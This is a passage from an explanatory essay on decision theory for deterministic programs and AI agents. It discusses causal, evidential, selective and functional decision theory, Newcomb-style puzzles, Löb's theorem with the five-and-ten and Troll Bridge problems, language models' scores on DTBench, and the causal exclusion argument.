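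Elga suggested a theory of this kind and noted that it is hard to say in general what to hold fixed in which decision, especially when one decision combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past. This is harder still for programs, because people can often tell which question is salient in a conversation, but a program would need a rule for identifying it. If its designer just lists the questions, that list determines which bet the program takes.

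### Keeping both, at a price

Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to hold the past and the laws fixed. One uses impossible worlds, which the philosopher Daniel Nolan has defended. In the nearest world where the agent acts differently, the past and the laws match ours and determine that it won't, but it does anyway. Apart from that contradiction, the world is as normal as it can be. Affirming the laws then wins if and only if they are true, so CDT gives the right answer. The drawback is that decision theory has to assign values to contradictory situations, which bothered Schwarz when he considered a similar idea.

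The other way is to read a bet on the laws as a bet on the laws of the actual world, whatever would have been true in some other world. If the agent had denied these laws, there might have been a miracle, but the agent would still have been wrong about the actual world. Physicists' arguments about the laws are naturally read this way. But somebody could insist on the original bet, and Williamson and Sandgren would then say that the agent faces no genuine decision, because its choice would affect the facts that determine what each option leads to.

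Both proposals bring back the problem with the past, because once P is held fixed, Bet 1 is again better by $9. Williamson and Sandgren give a simpler example. An agent can refuse a bet and get nothing, or accept a bet that pays $100 if it actually refuses and costs $10 if it actually accepts. If r is the agent's credence that it will accept, then under CDT the value of accepting is 100(1 − r) − 10r, or 100 − 110r. This is positive whenever r is below about 91%, so under CDT an agent that rarely gambles should accept a bet that it can only lose.

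If we hold the past and the laws fixed without impossible worlds, CDT may not be able to compare the bets. Lewis's formula evaluates each option under several hypotheses about what the agent can't affect. McNamara quotes Brian Hedden's objection that if such a hypothesis includes the whole past and the laws, it entails one of the acts and is inconsistent with the others. The others then have no defined value. The same problem arises in Newcomb's problem when a hypothesis includes a disposition that rules out an option. The philosopher Alexander Pruss has also argued that one of the two expected values is undefined.

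On this argument, CDT can't recommend Bet 1, because some of the values it needs to compare are undefined. The argument gives the agent no reason to take Bet 2 either, since an undefined value isn't a low one. The table for Ahmed's bet avoids undefined values only because P fixes the ancient state but not whether the laws hold up to the moment of choice. If determinism is true and the hypotheses include everything the agent can't affect, each hypothesis gives a value to only one option in any decision, even an ordinary one about whether to take an umbrella. Causal decision theorists therefore need less detailed hypotheses, and they have to say which details to leave out.

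### Leaving out what cannot happen

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept Lewis's account of counterfactuals but say an agent should ignore some of them. In their example, Simone is 99% confident of a claim about the past. If she bets on the claim, she wins a $10,000 car if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that if the claim is true, the past and the laws determine that she won't bet. It may well be true that she would win the car if she bet. But she could win only if the laws were violated, so she should not count this as a reason to bet.

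Their rule, selective causal decision theory, has three steps:

1. For each option, cross out the states in which taking it would violate the laws.
2. Rescale the agent's credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate expected value in the usual causal way.

This leaves Bet 1 with only the state in which P is false, so its value is −$1, and Bet 2 with only the state in which P is true, so its value is $1. Simone compares losing $10 with losing nothing and doesn't bet. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can make mistakes without breaking any law, so the agent crosses out no states and takes both boxes.

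Kment goes further and thinks an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, and Bet 2 only if P is true, so the agent takes Bet 2. Kment shows that this amounts to mixing the two main theories, where the agent uses EDT on the assumption that unaffected facts determine its act, uses CDT on the assumption that they don't, and takes a weighted average of the results.

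The mixture may rarely agree with CDT where CDT and EDT differ. With the figures used earlier for Newcomb's problem, EDT prefers one box by $979,000, while CDT prefers two by $1,000. If both options get the same weights, EDT needs a weight of only about 0.1% for one box to come out ahead. An agent that took determinism at all seriously would then usually take one box. Kment accepts that his view disagrees with CDT about some versions of the problem, and that he must give up the principle that an agent should prefer an option that does better in every state.

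Ahmed would replace CDT with EDT. Under EDT, P is certain to be false if the agent takes Bet 1 and certain to be true if it takes Bet 2, so the bets are worth −$1 and $1. This calculation needs no miracles, impossible worlds or crossing out. On his view, an agent making a decision chooses between roads that were separate all along, with different pasts as well as different futures, rather than between branches of a single road. Van Inwagen used a similar picture to argue that determinism leaves only one road within reach, whereas Ahmed uses it to describe the options of an agent that doesn't yet know which road it is on.

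### Credences that move with the prizes

Elga's proof assumes that the agent has the same credences in both cases. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, rejects this assumption because the prizes on offer affect what an agent expects to do, and so what it thinks the past determined.

In Fusco's example, a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go there. If you are 75% confident that you will stay, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As you become certain of staying, its value rises to $10. But if you became more than 40% confident of going, going would look better, and its value would rise to $15 as you became certain of it. Either choice looks right once you have made it, and Fusco's theory permits both.

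Similarly, an agent betting on the laws can grow confident that it will raise its hand, and an agent betting on the past can grow confident that it won't. By the time they act, their credences in H differ, so the inequalities in Elga's proof no longer apply to the same numbers. If one agent faces both cases at once, we have to add up the prizes. Keeping its hand down is then better in every state only if the bonus is worth more than being right about the laws, so there may be no conflict.

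This is a good reply to Elga's proof, but it doesn't help with Ahmed's original bet. Bet 1 is better by $9 at every value of q, so changes in q during deliberation don't affect which bet the agent prefers. The agent will take Bet 1 while growing more certain that it will lose a dollar.

### Denying that there is a choice

Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an agent in such a case can't consistently think that both options are open, so it isn't making a decision and CDT can't give it bad advice. As Sandgren and Williamson point out, this argument would apply to every decision if determinism were true. In Joyce's more careful version, whether the agent is making a decision depends on how we describe the situation. Whether to take an umbrella is a genuine decision, because we can describe the states as "rain" and "no rain", and neither entails what the agent does. In Ahmed's bet, the prizes depend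 on what the past determined, so the states have to include that information. Joyce thinks the agent is then only working out what it will do.

Sandgren and Williamson reply with cases in which advice still seems possible. In one of them, P rules out option A, Q rules out option B and R rules out option C:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| C | $10 | $10 | $0 |

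Every state leaves the agent two options, so the agent still has a choice to make. Option A pays $100 only in the state in which the agent cannot take it, so taking A is foolish however confident the agent is of P. Their rule values A at $0 and the other two options at $10 each. Joyce's reply seems to require either giving no advice in this case or counting the $100 when valuing A.

Ahmed argues that giving up determinism wouldn't remove the problem either. Suppose the laws involve chance, and an ancient state Q obtained in 80% of cases where the agent takes the second bet but only 20% of cases where it takes the first. The first bet wins $3 if Q obtained and loses $1 if not, while the second wins $1 if Q obtained and loses $3 if not. CDT favours the first bet because it pays $2 more whether or not Q obtained. But on average, people who take the first lose 20 cents (0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1),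 while people who take the second win 20 cents. This is less persuasive than the original bet, because nobody is certain to lose. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes against a fallible predictor can take the first bet for the same reason.

The denial that a deterministic agent really chooses is hard to apply to programs. If a deterministic program has to bet on its own file, it will output something, and its designer has to write the code that determines the output. Telling the designer that the program won't really be choosing doesn't help them write that code.

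### How certain the agent must be

Real hardware sometimes fails. Suppose the program with the saved file thinks each output equally likely beforehand, and that a fault swaps its output in a small fraction of runs. A program that takes Bet 1 will then occasionally win $10. If m is the probability that the output matches the file, EDT values the bets at

- Bet 1: 10(1 − m) − m = 10 − 11m
- Bet 2: m − 10(1 − m) = 11m − 10

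so Bet 2 is better when m is above 10/11, or about 91%. CDT favours Bet 1 at every value of m. Selective CDT depends on when the agent may cross a state out. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring complete certainty that an outcome is impossible, or a high enough credence, or knowledge, and don't choose between them. The table below uses the first of these and treats a run without any possibility of a fault as certain.

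| Output matches the file | CDT | Selective CDT, requiring certainty | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | Bet 1 | Bet 1 | Bet 1 |
| 99% of the time | Bet 1 | Bet 1 | Bet 2 |
| Always, with no fault possible | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 2 |

Since no computer is perfectly reliable, a program that required certainty would in practice take Bet 1 and lose nearly every time. A threshold such as 99% would avoid this, but it is hard to see why a program should change its bet when its credence falls from 99% to 98.99%. Sandgren and Williamson suggest that the threshold may be vague, as thresholds for many concepts are. But a designer still has to pick a number, and a low enough threshold would also make the program take one box in Newcomb's problem.

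Running the programs can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree on how much each program would win. A causal decision theorist who wants to take Bet 2 and both boxes needs a reason, independent of these two verdicts, for treating a past that rules out an act differently from a past that makes it very unlikely. That reason would also have to cover bets that mix the past with the laws, where the replies are most likely to differ. Evidential decision theorists don't need this distinction, but they do need to show that an agent can treat its own act as evidence about the past without reasoning like Pearl's patients, who avoid the doctor to keep from being ill.

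## Whether a choice that can be predicted or proved is still open

Many programs will deal with people who already know what the programs are going to do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. Anyone who has a program's code and its input can run it in advance and see what it chooses. A program can also have access to its own code, and in principle it could use that code to prove what it will do before it has finished deciding. Humans seldom face either situation, so they can usually ignore the question of whether a choice is still open once it has been predicted or proved.

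### Varying the output of a shared program

Suppose two copies of a program play a game in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither copy can affect the other, so if the program follows causal decision theory (CDT), each copy reasons that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get $1,000 each.

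Yudkowsky and Soares think this reasoning considers an outcome that can't happen. They compare the copies to two working calculators, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, both will. They say two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should ask which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, imagining that everything that depends on that output changes with it. This leaves the two copies with only two possible outcomes, $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, so they cooperate.

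The formula is the same as Pearl's, except for the variable that the agent sets:

- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(act = a))
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(U | …) is expected utility, P is the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and G is its graph of causal and logical dependencies. One node in the graph represents the output of the agent's own procedure, with arrows to its act and to anything else that computes or accurately represents that output. The agent sets this node to each option in turn, recalculates everything the arrows lead to, and takes the option with the highest expected utility.

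In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor that runs a copy of the agent, the prediction changes along with the act. Taking one box is therefore worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, the same figures as in evidential decision theory (EDT). This is equivalent to cutting the earlier graph of Newcomb's problem at the agent's disposition instead of at its act.

EDT and FDT differ when an agent's choice is correlated with something that doesn't depend on its decision procedure. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor has promised to send a certain letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the homeowner won't pay. The letter arrives. Under EDT the homeowner should pay, because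 paying would be excellent evidence that there are no termites. Under FDT, as under CDT, the homeowner should refuse, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on anybody's decision procedure. So an agent following FDT can take one box in Newcomb's problem without reasoning like Pearl's patients.

### If the output had been different

The drawback is that the alternatives are stranger. Under determinism, the option an agent rejects is incompatible with the past and the laws of nature, but here it is incompatible with arithmetic. What a program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If it returns "one box", then supposing that the same program returned "two boxes" for the same input is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337.

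Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of their theory. FDT needs the graph G as an input, and there is no general method for working out which arrows belong in it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks this is a serious gap. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, it would follow that had the program taken two boxes, the opaque box would have been both empty and full. It is also unclear how far a supposed change in output should spread, for example whether the program's outputs for other problems would change too.

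MacAskill adds in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the laws of nature rely on mathematics. When he tries to imagine a world where a truth of arithmetic is false, he imagines one without atoms, and imagining such a world doesn't help in choosing between boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people manage this kind of reasoning well enough. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if some conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An agent also needs only a narrow range of such suppositions, mostly about how predictors would respond to it. The reply is fair for a program that is still calculating, because it doesn't yet know which of its possible outputs is the contradictory one. The reply works less well once the program knows that it takes one box, because "if I took two" is then no longer like an unsettled conjecture.

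They also argue that CDT is no better off. The essay *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* gives the example of Chell, a deterministic robot facing Newcomb's problem. If she imagines acting differently while her program, her surroundings and the laws of physics stay the same, she imagines a contradictory world. A critical essay, also titled *Functional Decision Theory*, replies that CDT holds fixed only the facts about what causally depends on the act, not the initial conditions. A follower of CDT therefore never has to imagine an agent performing one act when the initial conditions determine another.

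The reply seems correct, and it suggests that the dispute over programs needn't involve false arithmetic. We can consistently imagine a program choosing differently because its code was different before anyone copied it, which would also have changed the prediction. We can also consistently imagine that a bit flipped after the copying, which would have left the prediction the same. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use something like the first approach and let the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given option. The main case this leaves out is two programs that compute the same function but have no common origin, since changing one in the past wouldn't change the other.

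### Choosing as if the evidence were open

An agent that follows FDT also treats some things it has already observed as though they were still open. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose there is a probability e that she wrongly expects payment from a victim who would refuse. A victim disposed to pay always loses $1,000, while one disposed to refuse loses e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is therefore better under FDT whenever e is below 0.1%, even for a victim who already has the blackmail letter.

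Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is being blackmailed and not being blackmailed isn't one of the options. MacAskill gives a more extreme example. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, ran a simulation of you and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. You can see the bomb and a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the only person left in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

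Under FDT you should take Left. If your procedure's output were Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there. If burning to death is as bad as losing V dollars, taking Left costs V / 10²⁴ dollars on average, which is less than $100 if V is less than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks this recommendation refutes FDT. He argues that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the option with the better outcome.

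Defenders of FDT can reply that agents who would take Left hardly ever see a bomb there, whereas agents who would take Right pay $100 almost every time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge decision theories by how much utility their followers get in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, not on how it reached its decision. By that measure, they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than its rivals.

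Schwarz answers that this depends on what we compare. Among people holding a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. If we ask instead which agent an engineer should build, one that refuses may be better, but the engineer can get the same benefit by building a follower of CDT that is too proud to pay. Schwarz also describes a man who is certain that having children would make him miserable and has reason to believe that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. Under FDT he should therefore have children, which will make him miserable, while followers of CDT in his position have happier lives.

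The engineer's question is the natural one to ask about programs, because someone chooses the code before anyone copies it. An engineer who expects blackmailers who read code has good reason to write a program that refuses to pay. This shows that the engineer had a choice between two programs, but not that a program that has already received the blackmail letter can still choose never to have received it.

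It is also unclear who counts as running the agent's program. MacAskill notes that a predictor might do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor isn't computing anyone's decision procedure, so FDT would presumably recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill reports that Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested accepting this result, but MacAskill thinks it removes much of the reason for adopting FDT. He adds that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer could be computing something different, or could be using the sign to mean "positive". This worry is small for an exact copy of a file on the same kind of hardware, but much larger for a predictor with a rough model of the program, which is probably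 what most predictors have.

### Appointments with Death

A follower of CDT at least has a stable preference in Newcomb's problem, but not in a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because the prediction in Death's appointment book was Aleppo.

Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on the story. Survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000, and Death's predictions are perfect. Let p be the agent's credence that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT:

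- Staying: $1,000,000 × (1 − p)
- Fleeing: $1,000,000 × p − $1,000

If the agent leans towards staying, it should expect Death in Damascus, so p rises and fleeing looks better. If it then leans towards fleeing, p falls and staying looks better. The two values are equal when p is 0.5005, so the gradual deliberation that Joyce describes stops there, with the agent 50.05% confident of staying. Under FDT, the agent does not waver, because Death's book changes with its decision. It dies either way, so it should stay and save $1,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses problems of this kind to argue for FDT against both older theories.

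Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a coin that the agent can toss, for a small fee, to choose where it goes. Even Death can't predict how the coin will land. Suppose the fee is $1 and travel is now free. Tossing the coin gives an even chance of survival, so it seems well worth a dollar. But under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth $1,000,000 × p, staying is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p), and tossing the coin is worth $499,999. At least one of the first two is always $500,000 or more, so tossing the coin is never the best option.

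The agent knows it is certain to die without the coin. It still refuses the coin because it evaluates each city as though its decision were independent of what is written in Death's book. On that assumption, it already has an even chance of surviving without paying anything.

Schwarz, in a post also called *Dicing with death*, defends CDT by asking what happens when the agent's deliberation ends in a tie. Something has to break the tie, and to the agent it will look like chance. Whether CDT does badly depends on whether Death can predict this tie-breaker:

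| What Death can predict | Followers of CDT | Followers of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | Half survive | Half survive, having paid the fee |
| Only the coin | Half survive | None survive |
| Only the tie-breaker | None survive | Half survive, having paid the fee |
| Both | None survive | None survive |

CDT therefore does worse than EDT only when Death can predict the tie-breaker but not the coin. Even then, Schwarz argues, CDT doesn't recommend remaining undecided between the cities, because an undecided agent can be sure that it will die. But tossing the coin isn't stable either, because an agent that is certain to toss it should think that Death can't know where it will be, so it could save the fee by going straight to Aleppo. No choice and no state of indecision is then rational, which Schwarz finds a little awkward but not absurd. He suggests that decision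 theory may give no answer here, or may need a further rule for picking the least bad state.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, questions whether the story makes sense. If even the agent can't tell how its tie will break, it is unclear how Death could know. A perfect simulation of the agent's deliberation would reach the same tie and stop there. Lu thinks people favour the coin because they imagine something like a penalty kick, where randomising at the last moment would defeat a goalkeeper who watches the kicker's muscles. But Lu thinks randomising would achieve nothing if the goalkeeper had committed to a side when the kicker walked onto the pitch and had kept his eyes closed since.

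For a program, however, it is easy to explain how Death could know. A deterministic program breaks ties with a pseudo-random generator, and someone who copies the program can also copy the generator's state, so the copy breaks the tie in the same way. The copy cannot predict a coin that relies on radioactive decay. The worst case for CDT, which looks contrived for human beings, is therefore normal for a deterministic program that can buy a quantum device. Physical openness is worth money in this case, because the tie-breaker is undetermined only for the agent, and only the physically undetermined coin protects against an opponent with a copy. Lu accepts that followers of CDT would do badly if the story is coherent, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

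### Proving that one will take the five

The cases so far involve someone else who knows what the agent will do, but an agent that reasons about its own code can have problems even without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways to make a theory like FDT precise. One uses graphs, and in the other the agent searches for proofs about what would follow from each action. Searching for proofs seems to avoid the problem of drawing the right arrows in a graph, since a proof about the program applies to every copy of it.

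The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the problem as two programs, each of which has access to the code of both:

- **The world, U**, returns 10 if the agent A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5.
- **The agent, A**, spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

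This looks safe, because the five isn't worth more than the ten. Yet if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five. Let S be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". In ordinary logic, "if p then q" counts as true whenever p is false. The agent's proof system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. Then A will find a proof in which x is greater than y, so A returns 5.
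3. So U returns 5, and the first half of S is true.
4. A doesn't return 10, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true because its first part is false.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

Nothing here proves S, because the argument began by supposing that a proof exists. Löb's theorem, from 1955, closes the gap. It states that if a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S. In symbols, with □S for "S is provable":

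□(□S → S) → □S

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Arithmetic can express such self-referring sentences.

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable too.
2. The system can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable.
3. Putting these together, S is provable.
4. We already know that if S is provable, S is true. So S is true.
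5. We have now shown that if L is provable, then S. But that is what L amounts to, so we have proved L.
6. Since L is provable, S follows.

So the agent finds a proof of S and takes the five. The proof contains no error, and S is true, since the agent does take the five. The agent's mistake is to treat "if A = 10 then U = 0" as information about what the ten would be worth, when it is true only because the agent won't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent's own action keeps the conditional true.

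The agent's choice does cause the outcome. If an engineer cut the agent's output line, as McCarthy and Hayes proposed, and sent a 10 in its place, the world would return 10. The agent can't make this cut itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people who describe the problem have already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can swap in a different agent, which is most of what they need to work out what another choice would cause. To the agent, which is part of the world, its own action is one more fact about the world that it can find out.

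Looking for the shortest proofs first sometimes helps, because the agent will quickly find that the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth 10. But if we replace the world with a more complicated program that gives the same results, the shortest proof may be the spurious one.

Adding some doubt about the hardware often fails too, because an agent that gives every option a positive probability can still have absurd expectations about the better one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray hits the agent and makes it do the opposite of what it decided, and it must then pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If an agent that follows EDT is nearly certain that it will take the $1, it expects to take the $100 only after being hit, for a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1.

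### Doing what one has proved one will not do

One remedy, which Demski calls the chicken rule in *Troll Bridge*, is for the agent to look first for a proof that it won't take a given option, and to take that option immediately if it finds one. In the five-and-ten problem, the system can read the code of U, so it can prove that if A = 10, then U = 10. If it could also prove S, it could prove that if A = 10, then U = 0, and therefore that A doesn't return 10. But the chicken rule would then make A return 10, so the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove S. The agent instead learns that the ten is worth 10, and takes it.

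This restores openness in the sense that, as long as its proof system is consistent, the agent can't prove before it acts that it will reject any of its options. Onlookers who assume the system is consistent can prove that the agent takes the ten. The agent can't give the same proof, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The code determines the choice, but the designer has built in the agent's ignorance of it, so the choice is undetermined for the agent, much as Levi thought it should be for anyone who is deliberating.

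Weaker versions of the rule apply to agents that learn from experience. Such an agent might take any option it gives a probability below some small threshold, or try a random option now and then. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent must not be able to foresee when it will do either, or it may treat what it learns then as irrelevant to normal occasions.

Trying actions at random can still mislead an agent about their consequences. Suppose an agent that sometimes acts at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. An unpredictable one-off theft might go unpunished, so the agent could learn that stealing benefits it. But if stealing were its settled policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it. The agent needs to know what would happen if it chose an act for a reason, which can differ from what happens when it does the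 same thing at random.

### A bridge that is safe only for the sane

The chicken rule has a deeper cost, which Demski explains using results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, which would be worth 10. It can wade through a stream instead, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Here, that means crossing because of the chicken rule. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove, crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and otherwise takes the option with the higher expected utility. It can reason as follows:

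1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. If I cross anyway, it can't be because crossing looked better than the stream, so it must be because of the chicken rule.
3. Then the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, it does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to −10, so it wades through the stream. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain of the explosion rather than cautious about a risk. Demski says that an agent that learns from experience and also reasons about proofs may cross successfully for a long time, then find this proof and never cross again.

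One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks this reasoning is sane in a version where the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is a good idea, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. A proof that crossing is safe would therefore also prove that the agent's own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agrees that an agent relying only on proofs cannot justify crossing, but objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode. A chess player has to work out the consequences of an odd-looking move to learn whether it is good. She could never find out if she assumed that any such move would show that she had gone mad and would play the rest of the game badly.

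Demski sees a catch-22 in which agents are misled by spurious proofs without the chicken rule and by the argument about the bridge with it. The five-and-ten problem is more worrying because it needs only a choice between two banknotes, while the bridge problem needs a troll that inspects the agent's reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't count the bridge problem as fair, since it penalises the agent for how it reached its decision. Even if the set-up is unfair, the agent's belief about the bridge is still mistaken by any reasonable standard.

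Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust its future self. If an agent could prove in general that whatever it later proves is true, the theorem would let it prove anything, including falsehoods. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents keep their properties over time. Stuart Armstrong observed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they build on this to sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results are progress on whether an agent can rely on its later choices, but they don't provide the missing account of what would follow from an option the agent can prove it won't take.

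### How language models answer

Language models are in some ways the closest existing thing to the agents in these puzzles. Many copies of one model run at once, and its developers can test it before anyone else uses it. DTBench is a set of multiple-choice questions, mostly written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, about situations in which an agent's choice gives information about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on them. A typical question tests whether the model can work out what a situation implies for an agent whose behaviour is accurately predicted. Another 130 questions ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and have no correct answers.

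Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. A second expert checked every answer, and Cooper and colleagues think the highest achievable score is at or near 100%, so the test has little room left to separate the best models. These models evidently no longer have difficulty understanding the problems.

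It is less clear which theory the models prefer. Two informal polls, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* and *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found that all the major models tested would take one box. The second suggests that the models may simply have absorbed the most common view in their training text. The first mentions pilot results in which fewer models cooperated with a twin than took one box, although the two problems have nearly the same structure. If those results hold up, the models' answers reflect how familiar each puzzle is more than they reflect any settled theory.

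A model's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produces its choices, as *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns. The decisive evidence would come from observing a model play against its own copies, with something at stake, in a game it doesn't recognise as a famous puzzle.

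## Whether the choice or what lies behind it is the cause

Suppose a delivery robot takes a short cut through a park and knocks over a cyclist. People would naturally say that the robot's choice of route caused the accident. But currents in its circuits produced the choice, training shaped how it weighs speed against risk, and designers decided how to train it. Any of these might seem more like the real cause.

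The circuits are a special case because they don't come before the choice. When the robot chooses to go to the park, its circuits are in a state that amounts to making that choice, and that state is enough to turn the wheels. If the circuits fully cause the movement, the choice may not contribute anything to it.

### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument about people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as a conflict between four claims that each look plausible:

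1. Some events have mental causes.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Mental causes are distinct from physical ones.
4. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except when two separate processes converge on it, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning both set fire to a house.

Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. The second claim implies that something physical in her brain and muscles is sufficient for this, and the third implies that her desire is distinct from it. Her desire supervenes on her brain state, which means that it can't change unless her brain state changes, so it isn't a separate process as the lightning is. The fourth claim then implies that her desire doesn't cause her to eat the peach. The same reasoning applies to a robot's goal and the hardware state that realises it.

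Some people may accept this conclusion about robots, but the argument, if it works, is hard to limit to them. Whether a transistor is switched on supervenes on what its electrons are doing, so the circuits would lose their causal power too, and no software bug would ever have caused a crash.

In this argument, the fact that training and designers came first is not a reason to deny that the choice is a cause. The fourth claim concerns only causes that occur at the same time, so it allows the designers' decisions to be sufficient for the code and the code to be sufficient for the turn.

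### The cause as what makes the difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that being sufficient for an effect isn't the same as causing it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which somebody trains a pigeon to peck at every red thing and nothing else. When the pigeon pecks at a crimson target, the target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so the target's redness made the difference.

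On their account, F causes G if two counterfactuals are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

The first condition has to hold in all relevantly similar situations, not just the one that occurred. It rules out causes that aren't specific enough, and the second condition rules out causes that are too specific.

A robot might turn left at a fork because its goal is to reach the library. Its only other possible destination is the station, to the right. We can compare the goal with the exact physical state of the robot's memory, down to the charge in each cell.

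| | Goal of reaching the library | One exact hardware state |
|---|---|---|
| If it were present, would the robot turn left? | Yes | Yes |
| If it were absent, would the robot not turn left? | Yes, it would head for the station | No, a slightly different charge would store the same goal |

The goal passes both tests, but the hardware state fails the second. List and Menzies apply the same reasoning to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in monkeys' brains and predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions relied on average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing give the same average. So the monkey's intention, not the exact sequence of firing, made the difference to its reach.

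Under these tests, the cause can also lie at the lower level. In the earlier case where the robot's clock broke the tie between two routes, the last digit of the clock made the difference. The robot's goal fails the first test, because the robot would have had the same goal but turned right if the digit had been odd.

List holds that choices are open at the level of the agent. If the robot's goals and beliefs leave both turns possible, and the situations in which it takes each turn count as similar, those goals and beliefs can't make the difference between the turns. But once the robot has settled on "left", that state can pass both tests for causing where the robot ends up. A choice can therefore be undetermined by everything else at its level and still cause what follows.

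### Where the reply is disputed

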